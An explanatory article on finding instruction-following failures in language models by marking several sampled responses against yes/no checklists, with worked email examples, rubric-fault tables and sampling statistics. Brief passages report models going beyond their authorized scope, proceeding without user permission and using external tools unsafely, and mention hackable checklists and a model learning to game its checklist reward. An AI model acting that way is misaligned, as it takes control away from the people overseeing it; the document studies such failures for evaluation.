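# Detecting instruction-following failures by scoring several sampled responses against a checklist

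## What the method measures and why one response is not enough

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit, a file format or a subject to leave out. An instruction-following failure is a response that breaks at least one of these requirements. To find such failures by checklist scoring over repeated samples, a tester gives a model the same prompt several times and marks each response against a list of yes/no questions. The marks show which requirements the model misses and how often.

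### Breaking an instruction and getting the answer wrong

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt that shows how following instructions differs from being accurate or writing well. The prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The response printed in the paper follows these instructions by giving John Gamgee, London and 1876 in a single line. If the year were changed to 1976, the answer would be wrong, but it would still follow the instructions because it would include all three parts and stay under the word limit. An accurate 900-word history of refrigeration would break that limit. Clumsy prose would not break the instructions unless the prompt included a requirement about style.

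A constraint is a requirement that a prompt places on the response. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts constraints into five types: content (mention the main characters of a novel), linguistic (write in Victorian English), style (keep a respectful tone), format (write a sonnet) and number (write 500 words). A constraint can belong to more than one type. For instance, a request for a critique of a particular painting constrains both the subject and the form.

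The distinction between following an instruction and answering well is clear for word counts but less clear for other requirements. One of the easier InFoBench prompts asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its checklist questions is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people will struggle to agree on the answer. Knowing where a requirement comes from helps to draw the distinction. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criteria that an evaluator extracts from the instructions, general dimensions of quality, and expectations that users hold but never state. Instruction-following failures, in the strict sense, are failures to meet the criteria that come from the instructions.

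A checklist item is a yes/no question that tests whether a response meets one requirement. Many papers call the list a rubric and the item a criterion, and sometimes give each criterion a weight. Chen and colleagues call such criteria "atomic" because the evaluator decides only whether the response meets each one, not how well. In InFoBench, even a minor deviation gets a "no". If a prompt asks for ten one-sentence reviews and one runs to two sentences, the response fails that item just as it would if all ten were too long.

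### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

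p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out.

Suppose the prompt asked for a two-sentence summary and the model has just finished the second sentence. For simplicity, assume only two tokens can come next: one that ends the response, with a score of 2, and one that starts a third sentence, with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the model breaks the instruction by starting a third sentence about 12% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so about 2% of the time, and at temperature 2 about 27%. The prompt, the model and the two scores are the same in all three cases, and only the temperature changes.

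A real response involves hundreds of such draws, and each token becomes part of the text the model continues from. A different opening phrase can therefore lead to a different outline, and so to a different length. A sample is one response drawn this way for a given prompt, and drawing again can give a different response.

Testers can remove most of this variation by always taking the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and it is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero. Small numerical differences between runs can still change the choice when scores are close. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding by default so that other researchers can reproduce its results. However, the tester then sees only one of the responses the model could give. In the example above, greedy decoding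 ends the summary on time in every run, but a user at temperature 1 gets a third sentence about one time in eight.

One response is weak evidence of how reliably a model meets a constraint. If the model meets it four times in five, most people who check a single response will see nothing wrong. Those who see a failure can't tell whether the model fails occasionally or every time.

Testing many prompts once each does not solve this problem. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, OpenAI reports results from its test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The 48% rate would fit a model that oversteps every time on about half of the tasks and never on the rest, but it would fit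 equally well a model that oversteps about half of the time on every task. A developer could look for and study the tasks that cause the first model to overstep, whereas the second model is unpredictable on every task. Only repeated samples of the same task can distinguish the two.

### The mark table

A mark is the yes or no that a tester records for one response on one item. The marks for one prompt form the mark table, which has a row for each sample and a column for each item. As an example, one of the harder InFoBench prompts requires ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points. Qin and colleagues break this prompt into eight questions. The questions below are shortened from theirs, and the marks are invented.

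| Sample | Hotel reviews? | Exactly ten? | One sentence each? | Five positive, five negative? | Right prefix? | Summary present? | Summary in two sentences? | Summary captures the reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
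| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Of the 40 marks, 35 are "yes", so a single overall score would be 87.5%. Unlike that score, the columns show that all five failures are on two items, both about counting sentences. The model has no difficulty with the prefix or with the balance of positive and negative reviews. The summary has the right length in two of the five samples and the reviews in three, so both failures are intermittent, meaning the model can meet the constraint but often does not. The rows show that in both samples where the reviews ran long, the summary ran long too. With five samples that could be luck. If the pattern held over more samples, the tester would suspect that both failures have the same cause, perhaps that some responses are wordier overall.

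If all five "no" marks were in the column for the summary's length, the score would still be 87.5%, but every response would break the same instruction and none would be fully correct. Sampling again would probably not help, because the failure is consistent. The five marks could also all be in one row, for example if one response stopped after its fourth review. That response would lack the ten reviews, the even split and the summary. It would also fail the two questions about the summary's length and content, because a response that omits the relevant material gets a "no". The other four responses would be perfect, and the checklist would count the fifth response's single fault five times. A developer would respond quite differently to each of these tables, but the 87.5% score doesn't distinguish between them.

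### From average accuracy to reliability

Checklist scoring came before the practice of applying it to several samples. In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues published IFEval, a benchmark that uses only constraints a simple program can verify, because human evaluation was slow and costly and a model acting as evaluator could be wrong. They listed 25 types of constraint, including a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an answer entirely in JSON (a structured data format) and a response without commas. They then wrote 541 prompts that each contain one or more of these constraints. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.76% of the individual instructions and every instruction in 43.07% of the prompts.

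Even a check done by a program can misjudge a response. If a prompt tells the model to end an email with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a plain text comparison fails the response because of the added asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score, which accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, such as one with the formatting marks or the first line removed. This raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction to 79.30%. However, the loose score can also pass responses that should fail, such as one that meets its word limit only after the program deletes a line.

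Code cannot check whether a summary captures the key points of ten reviews. InFoBench, from January 2024, extended checking to such constraints with 2,250 yes/no questions for 500 prompts. An expert wrote each prompt and its questions, and a second expert had to agree that the questions were clear and could not be split further. The score is the share of questions answered "yes" across all prompts, so prompts with longer checklists count more. The harder prompts are about half of the set but have 1,560 of the questions, or 69%.

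Qin and colleagues also tested whether the extra labour was worthwhile. Three experts in language processing rated responses from five models on a scale from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions for the same responses. The experts agreed more closely on the questions than on the ratings, particularly for the harder prompts. This is decent evidence for breaking an instruction into parts, but agreement between experts does not by itself establish that the questions were the right ones.

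Writing thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so researchers soon had models write them. For the benchmark WildBench, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus generated five to ten checklist items per task, according to *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o extracted the requirements from each instruction, and two people checked a tenth of the instructions. Furuhashi and colleagues compared six ways of generating checklists and found that none was best across tasks and evaluating models.

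*Eureka* (2024), a comparison of nine models, already found the stronger ones close to 100% on some IFEval categories, such as the language of the response. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% overall, which they call near the ceiling. One response was to make the constraints harder, as in IFBench, which has 58 types and which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes as the more challenging successor. GPT-5's score means it passed about 519 of the 541 prompts, but a single run doesn't show how many of those it would pass again. Dong and colleagues studied reliability across slightly altered prompts, using an extended benchmark called IFEval++. Reliability across repeated samples of the same prompt can be measured with pass^k, the probability that all k samples succeed.

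A model that does not follow instructions reliably may not be released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope; it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The Wall Street Journal's account, available as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes a model that would proceed without asking the user's permission and would "at times" turn to external tools even if that might be unsafe. One trial without such behavior cannot rule it out.

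For a tester with a prompt and a model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the checklist, turning each constraint in the prompt into a yes/no item.
2. Draw several samples from the model for the same prompt.
3. Mark every sample on every item, with a code check where a program can decide and otherwise with a person or a judge (a language model asked to mark the response, which makes errors of its own).
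4. Compute scores from the mark table, for single items and for whole responses.
5. Interpret the pattern: which items fail in nearly every sample, which fail in some, and which fail together.

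## Writing a checklist that can find failures

A tester can count a failure only if some item on the checklist tests for it. The work therefore starts with the prompt, which the tester reads phrase by phrase, writing a question for each requirement. Take an invented prompt for a shop's customer-service assistant:

> Write an email to a customer whose order, 48213, is late. Use at most 60 words. Give the order number, apologise exactly once and name the warehouse closure as the cause. Do not use exclamation marks, and end with a question.

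The prompt places six constraints on the response, and each becomes one item.

| Item | Question | Rule for doubtful cases | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the email have at most 60 words? | Count from the greeting to the signature, without the subject line | Code check |
| 2 | Does the email give the order number 48213? | The subject line counts | Code check |
| 3 | Does the email apologise exactly once? | "Sorry", "we apologise" and "please forgive" are all apologies | Judge |
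| 4 | Does the email name the warehouse closure as the cause of the delay? | "Problems at the warehouse" is too vague | Judge |
| 5 | Is the email free of exclamation marks? | The subject line counts | Code check |
| 6 | Does the email end with a question? | Look at the last sentence before the sign-off | Judge |

Even short constraints need rules like those in the third column. The prompt does not say whether the subject line counts towards the 60 words, or whether a signature may follow the closing question. Another tester could settle these points differently, but it is best to settle them before seeing the responses, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever reading the responses satisfy.

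### One requirement per item

A tester might merge items 3 and 4 into "Does the email apologise exactly once and name the warehouse closure as the cause?" Suppose four out of ten responses apologise twice and two others blame the courier. The merged item gets six "no" marks, and the mark table doesn't show that the model missed two different instructions. Splitting the item again fixes this, because the apology item then gets four "no" marks and the cause item gets two.

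An email can fail item 3 by containing no apology or more than one. This can stay a single item because the prompt states it as one requirement, but a tester who expects both kinds of failure could split it into "at least one apology" and "at most one apology".

Alternatives should usually stay in one checklist item. If the prompt had allowed the email to name either the warehouse closure or a courier strike, and each had its own item, every email that named only one would fail the other item.

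In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how much splitting criteria changes scores. They worked mainly with HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria and assigned points to each. They replaced each criterion that had several parts with one criterion per part, divided the points equally, and had the same model regrade the same responses. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained one, because responses could now earn partial credit. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, because meeting one part no longer earned full credit. Dixit and Hosseini concede that the physicians may have meant "at least one of" literally, in which case the original criterion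 was right.

Splitting the compound items did not change the ranking of the six models compared, so compound items may do little harm to a leaderboard. They do more harm when a tester is looking for failures and needs to know which part of an item failed.

### Wording an item

"Yes" should mean success on every item. If an item asked "Does the email contain an exclamation mark?", a flawless email would get five "yes" marks and one "no", as if it had broken an instruction. Item 5 therefore asks whether the email is free of exclamation marks.

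An item should also make sense on its own. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, gives the judge only the response and a single item, without the original prompt. Such a judge could not mark "Does the email give the correct order number?" because it would not have the number, so item 2 includes it. For the same reason, *Rubricon* rules out items that depend on another item or its mark.

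### Choosing between a code check and a judge

Language models are poor at counting characters and words, so a program should decide any item that it can test exactly. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklist scores to train a model. They had another model write such programs and told it to write one only if it was highly confident that code could verify the requirement exactly.

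Items 1, 2 and 5 of the email checklist meet that standard, but item 4 does not. A search for the words "warehouse closure" would fail an email that says "our warehouse was closed" and pass one that says the delay had nothing to do with the warehouse closure. For item 6, a program could test whether the last character is a question mark, but it would fail every email with a signature after the question, so a judge is safer unless the prompt forbids a signature.

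When a program could check a checklist item, Viswanathan and colleagues averaged its result, either 0 or 100, with a judge's score from 0 to 100. A tester looking for failures should probably not average the two. If an email must not contain exclamation marks, and the program finds one but the judge gives the email 90, the average is 45 even though the email has plainly broken the instruction.

### Items that apply only under a condition

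Some requirements apply only in certain cases. If the condition concerns the situation, the tester can usually tell whether it applies before sampling. For example, if the prompt says to offer free delivery on orders over £50, the tester knows what the order is worth and can include or omit the checklist item accordingly.

A conditional item is harder to score when its condition depends on the response. Suppose the prompt added: "If you offer a refund, say when the customer will receive it." An email that offers no refund has neither met this requirement nor broken it. If four out of ten responses offer a refund and three of those give a date, the pass rate among the emails the item applies to is 75%. Marking the other six "yes" raises the rate to 90%, which understates how often the model omits the date, while marking them "no" lowers it to 30% by counting six failures that never happened.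 The cleanest solution is to leave those six cells blank and report how many responses the item applied to.

InFoBench's rule is to answer a checklist question "no" when the response lacks the material the question asks about. This works for its hotel prompt, which requires a summary, but it would be wrong for the refund, because the email doesn't have to mention one.

### Where the items come from

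InFoBench's experts wrote their items by hand, but a model can also draft them. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for checklist evaluation, sorts the published methods into five types. A direct generator writes questions from the prompt. A contrastive generator also uses the differences between responses of varying quality. The other three types produce one list for a whole dataset. An inductive generator works from reviewers' comments, a deductive generator breaks broad qualities such as coherence into questions, and an interactive generator uses records of people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate. A list for a whole dataset cannot include a question about order 48213, so only direct and contrastive generators are much use for finding failures on a particular prompt.

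Viswanathan and colleagues compared these two approaches on InFoBench's 500 instructions. In their direct method, a model extracts a checklist from the instruction. In their candidate-based method, models first write responses of varying quality, and a model then lists all the ways those responses could fail. They later used this second method to build a large training set, with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters writing the responses and a 72-billion-parameter model writing the lists. In the comparison, GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers did the same by hand for 50 of the easier instructions.

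| Rated by | Method | Atomicity (one requirement per item) | Comprehensiveness | Objectiveness | Naturalness (items follow from the instruction) | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Direct | 68.0 | 74.0 | 88.5 | 94.9 | 38.0 |
| Researchers | Candidate-based | 90.0 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 98.6 | 69.2 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | Candidate-based | 99.0 | 64.8 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 51.2 |

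The candidate-based lists were most clearly better on atomicity, but only in the hand ratings. GPT-4o rated both kinds of list as almost perfectly atomic, so it may have missed compound items that people noticed. The two evaluations gave opposite results on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe the overall trends as consistent. The hand ratings favored the candidate-based list for 28 instructions and the direct list for 19, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o favored the direct list, 256 to 203, which is less likely to be chance but reflects only one model's judgments. The researchers also report that training worked better with the candidate-based lists.

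Zhou and Tan got a slightly different result when they ran both methods on 100 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The direct list gave the preferred response a higher score in 75 pairs, and a version of the candidate-based method did so in 70. A difference of five pairs is too small to show that either method is better. The result also fits the finding by Furuhashi and colleagues that no way of generating checklists was best everywhere.

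Reading some responses is still useful because it shows where the checklist's wording is too loose. A model that reads only the email prompt will probably repeat the six constraints in much the same words. But one draft might apologise in the first line and again before the signature, while another might blame "circumstances at our warehouse". From these, the tester can see that item 3 needs a rule about what counts as an apology and item 4 needs one about vague causes.

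A checklist written from sample drafts can become too specific to the errors in those drafts. If small models wrote them, the list may cover their mistakes thoroughly and miss those of the stronger model under test. The list writer may also turn a pleasing feature of one draft, such as a discount, into a requirement that the prompt never stated. A reasonable compromise is to use drafts from several models, keep only the items that the tester can trace to the prompt, and score responses that were not used to write the list.

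### How model-written items compare with human ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the stricter approach of hiding the responses from the people who wrote the items. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the items they agreed on. Most final lists had four to six items.

RubricBench consists of 1,147 pairs of responses in which people preferred one response. The researchers chose pairs that could mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long. Earlier judges and scoring models picked the better response only 40 to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Judges that wrote their own checklist items first reached about 58%. Supplying human-written items instead revealed an accuracy gap of 27% between the two kinds of list,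 which more computation did not close.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to implicit requirements. If a prompt asks for a walking tour for elderly people, the annotators add that the route needs rest breaks, whereas models tend to check only what the prompt states. The gap would probably be smaller for the email, whose constraints are all explicit, and for pairs that the researchers had not chosen for their difficulty. Even so, the result is a good reason for a person to read a model-written list before using it.

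Two of RubricBench's measures can help with that review. If a hand-written list has M items and the model's list matches H of them, then

recall = H / M

and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's items that match nothing on the hand-written list. Suppose a model writes eight items for the email. Five match items 1 to 5, and the other three require a greeting, a delivery date and a warm tone. Recall is 5/6, or 83%, and the hallucination rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The missing item about the closing question means that the tester will never see that failure. The three extra items can produce "no" marks for emails that followed every instruction.

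Some testers want to know whether a response meets unstated expectations. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for these expectations in advice on the web. Given a prompt for an academic talk, for example, it searches for guidance on the parts of a good talk, selects the most expert and relevant pages, and turns their advice into criteria. People rated the usefulness of each criterion from 1 to 3. Web criteria averaged 2.46, human-written ones 2.69, and those taken directly from the instruction 2.94. The web criteria were also much less obvious, as intended. They are best kept on a separate list, because an email that leaves out an unrequested delivery date may be unhelpful but has not broken an instruction.

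### Common faults and how often they occur

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens et al., 2026) catalogues the ways a rubric can go wrong. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources in four rounds, revising their list of faults after each round until they found no new ones, and ended with eight. The table gives an invented example of each fault for the email, along with the share of human-written and model-written rubrics in which the experts found that fault.

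| Fault | Example for the email | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic: one item tests several requirements | "Does it apologise once and name the warehouse closure?" | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Subjective: the wording depends on taste | "Is the apology sincere?" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded: the item lacks a fact needed to mark it | "Is the order number correct?" | 42.1% | 46.7% |
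| Rigid or misaligned: the item is stricter than the prompt or tests something else | "Does it open with 'We apologise'?" | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Redundant: two items test the same thing | "Is it free of exclamation marks?" and "Does it avoid exclamation marks?" | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Missing: no item tests a requirement | A list without the 60-word limit | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Low-signal: good and bad responses score nearly the same | A list that tests only for English and a greeting | 21.1% | 40.0% |
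| Hackable: a response can score full marks without being good | A list that only searches for "48213", "sorry" and "warehouse closure" | 0.0% | 13.3% |

A rigid item produces false failures, since an email can apologise properly without opening with "We apologise". A missing item hides real failures, and a hackable list can too. Redundant items cause one failure to be counted twice. Qi and colleagues do not treat items as redundant merely because one depends on the other. In the earlier hotel example, whether the summary is present and whether it has two sentences are separate questions, even though a missing summary fails both.

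Model-written rubrics were more often vague or compound, while human-written ones were more often too strict or off target. The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so the smaller differences mean little. Pairs of experts agreed on 87% of decisions, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). Compound items had the lowest kappa, 0.54. Qi and colleagues also found that judges disagreed with people more often when rubrics had more faults, though the correlation was weak at 0.16.

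Dixit and Hosseini checked HealthBench Professional for the same eight faults, this time using models as auditors. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the 1,135 physician-written criteria as rigid or misaligned, 40.7% as subjective and 29.6% as non-atomic. It also found that 97.7% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied.

Those figures depend heavily on the auditor. Across five models, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with a low-signal rubric ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. When Dixit and Hosseini counted only faults that most of the five models flagged, 55.9% of criteria were rigid or misaligned and 11.3% were non-atomic, while 89.1% of conversations were still missing a criterion. Even these rates are rough, because there were no human labels to compare them against. But they suggest that physicians' expertise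 did not prevent faults in the wording and coverage of the criteria.

A tester should be cautious about having a model check the list. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's fault labels with those of experts on 50 rubrics, using the F1 score, which is 1 only if the model finds every fault and raises no false alarms. The model scored 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.64 for compound items and zero for hackable rubrics. In a later version of *RIFT*, the researchers planted known faults in expert-written rubrics. Merging two criteria into one raised the criteria's average relevance rating, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A tester who keeps whichever draft list a model rates as most relevant may therefore end up with more compound items. Searching each item for "and" is a quick way to catch them.

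### Probing the list before use

A list can pass all these checks and still let bad responses through. Tkachenko and colleagues look for such gaps by having models write responses that exploit them. In what they call completeness probing, a model writes a response intended to satisfy every item on the current list. A separate model, which sees the prompt and the response but not the list, reports what is missing or incomplete. Relevant omissions become new items unless the list already covers them. In negative probing, a model writes responses that are deliberately bad in ways the list may overlook, and a reviewer identifies their defects.

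The email checklist shows what a probe can find. Consider this response:

> Order 48213 is late because of the warehouse closure. Sorry. OK?

The response meets all six items in eleven words. A reviewer who saw only the prompt and the response might object that it has no greeting, gives no delivery date and hardly counts as an email. The prompt doesn't require a greeting or a date, so neither needs a new item. But it does require an email to a customer, and none of the six items tests for that. To rule out this response, a tester could add a seventh item: "Is the response written as an email to the customer?"

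During training, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes learned to produce a general overview of the response instead of the response itself. So they added an item to every checklist that tested whether the response addressed the request directly, left out irrelevant material, and suited the context. The addition was sensible, but it combined several requirements in one item.

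To test each step, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses with their generated rubrics and with experts' rubrics for the same tasks, then measured how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Averaged over four benchmarks, agreement was 0.362 before probing, 0.388 after negative probing and 0.395 after completeness probing. Removing misleading items raised it to 0.408, and a second round of the process raised it to 0.428. The generated rubrics still ranked responses quite differently from the experts' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

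The system breaks the prompt into separate requirements and checks whether the checklist covers each one. This step left average agreement unchanged at 0.362, but it may still be valuable for detecting failures because it directly finds instructions that have no checklist item.

Other parts of *Rubricon* are better suited to telling better responses from worse ones, which is its purpose, than to finding failures. When it borrows items from rejected drafts, it skips any that every example response passes. Such an item doesn't help rank responses, but in a search for failures it usefully shows that the model reliably meets that constraint. The system also removes an item if a weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than a stronger model's. Suppose the weaker model keeps 90% of its emails within 60 words, while the stronger model does so for only 60%. The system would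 delete item 1 and lose the evidence that the stronger model breaks the word limit in four out of ten emails.

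## Choosing how many responses to sample, and from which prompts

Once the checklist is ready, the tester has to decide how many responses to sample and whether to draw them from one prompt or many. The tester chooses the model's settings before sampling, because an item's pass rate, the share of samples that meet the item, describes one model under one group of settings.

### Settings to fix and report

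Providers update and withdraw models, so a tester should record the exact version. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, included the September 2025 version of the model Qwen-Plus in its main benchmark. The researchers could no longer access that version when they ran a follow-up comparison, so they used one from December. Readers know about the switch only because the researchers reported both dates.

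*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has a fuller record: each model's API name, a temperature of 0, roughly medium reasoning effort where the provider allows it, and a limit of 10,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. But names such as "gpt-5.4" carry no date, so they may not identify the version. The token limit is also worth reporting, because a model that uses most of its tokens on reasoning may stop halfway through an email and fail the item about the closing question.

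Temperature needs the most thought. Setting it to zero makes results easier to repeat, but it can hide failures, as in the earlier example of the two-sentence summary, or exaggerate them. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model is 55% likely to add a second apology before the signature, and that this depends on a single token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likelier token, so every test email contains two apologies and the failure looks consistent, although 45% of the emails that users receive would pass.

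*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a framework called Stochastic CHAOS, whose proponents argue that testing a single deterministic response conceals unlikely behavior and underestimates what a model can do. It makes sense to sample at the temperature users will get. If that temperature is zero, repeated samples will mostly agree, and the tester should use the budget for more prompts.

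The system prompt, instructions that a developer places before the user's message, also affects results. Dong and colleagues tried six, including three that gave the model a persona and one that told it to follow instructions better. Some personas lowered a reliability score, the share of cases in which a model follows every prompt in a set of ten related ones, by up to 8.2%. The reminder to follow instructions did not help. One persona considerably worsened Qwen3-8B's results but had little or no effect on the larger LLaMA-3.3-70B, so a system prompt that is harmless for one model may harm another.

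Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), raising it from "none" to "high" increased GPT-5.4's recall on a citation task from 64.0% to 82.0% for hard cases, but only from 97.7% to 99.4% for easy ones. Dong and colleagues tested instruction following, which the citation task did not, and found that more effort usually made models more reliable but made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

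Finally, the samples should be independent. If the tester asks for ten emails in one conversation, the later emails will depend on the earlier ones, which become part of the model's input. Each sample should therefore start a new conversation. The tester should also turn off any response cache and avoid reusing a random seed, since a cache or a repeated seed could produce ten copies of one sample.

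### How many samples reveal a failure

Suppose a model fails item 3 of the email checklist, the one about apologising exactly once, in a fraction p of its emails. One email passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent emails all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model fails 5% of the time, ten samples reveal the failure with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. A tester who draws ten samples is more likely to miss this failure than to see it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

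n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 59 samples for a 5% failure rate and 299 for a 1% rate, rounded up. For rare failures, 3/p is a good approximation.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 10 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

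The table applies to one item at a time. A response fails as a whole if it fails any item, so detecting that something is wrong usually takes fewer samples than finding every fault.

By the same equation, an item can pass in all ten samples and still have a substantial failure rate. The probability of ten clean samples, (1 − p)^10, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is 26%. So after ten clean samples, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 26%. Likewise, an item that fails in all ten samples could still have a pass rate of up to 26%, so a failure that looks consistent may be intermittent.

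When all samples pass an item, the usual formula for uncertainty is misleading. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of a pass rate q measured over n samples is √(q(1 − q)/n). This is zero when the observed q is 1, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an estimated error of zero does not establish that the true probability is exactly 0 or 1.

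The formula is more useful when some responses pass and others fail. It shows that measuring a failure rate takes more samples than noticing a common failure. If the true pass rate is 80%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and halving that error takes 40 samples.

### How repeatable item pass rates are

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how much pass rates vary between batches of samples. They were developing a way to train models with rubrics, and had 48 responses to each prompt, each marked yes or no on every rubric item. They split the 48 responses into six blocks of eight and compared each item's pass rate across blocks.

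Across four datasets, the correlation between blocks was 0.94 to 0.96. It was this high at least partly because many items are so easy or so hard for a model that any eight responses give nearly the same result. In a related analysis of groups of responses to the same prompt, 52% to 81% of items, depending on the dataset and model, received the same mark on every response.

Yazdani and colleagues define uncertain items as those with a pass rate between 10% and 90% over all 48 responses. For these items, the correlation fell to about 0.71, and the majority mark differed between blocks of eight responses for 26% to 32% of them. A model could therefore appear to usually meet a requirement in one block and usually miss it in the next.

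Eight samples are therefore a reasonable first batch. They identify most of the items that a model nearly always meets or nearly always misses, and the tester can then draw more samples for prompts with mixed marks. The reported pass rate should come from the second batch. Some items chosen for doing badly in the first batch will have been merely unlucky, so the pass rates of the chosen items will tend to rise in the second even if the model has not changed.

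### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

Now suppose the tester can sample at most 1,000 responses and wants to know how often a model keeps to a word limit across all kinds of customer emails. The responses could come from 1,000 prompts with one sample each, from 100 prompts with ten samples each, or more generally from m prompts with n samples each, where mn = 1,000.

Two things make the resulting average uncertain. Some prompts are harder than others, so the result depends on which prompts the tester happened to choose. Call the variance of the true pass rates between prompts B. The responses to a single prompt also vary. If a prompt's true pass rate is q, the variance of one mark is q(1 − q); call its average over prompts W. Taking n samples of each prompt divides W by n but leaves B alone, and averaging over m prompts divides both by m. As Milletarì and Kundu derive in different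 notation, the variance of the overall average is

B/m + W/(mn)

The standard error is its square root. For example, B and W would both be 0.09 for a model that passes about 76% of the time overall and whose pass rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error is then 0.013 with 1,000 prompts sampled once each, and 0.031 with 100 prompts sampled ten times each. Unlimited further samples of the same 100 prompts would reduce it only to 0.030, because they add no information about other prompts.

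*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on training models, gives a formula for the same point. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, n responses to that prompt carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is B/(B + W), or 0.5, so ten responses to one prompt carry about as much information as 1.8 responses to different prompts. For estimating an average, the 1,000 responses from 100 prompts are no better than one response to each of 182 prompts.

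Testers who treat repeated attempts at the same task as if they came from separate tasks will think their results are more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average pass rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as if they came from separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of that.

The term B/m matters only if the tester wants to generalise to other prompts. A shop that sends the model the same prompt every day, and wants to know only how well that prompt works, can sample all its responses from that prompt.

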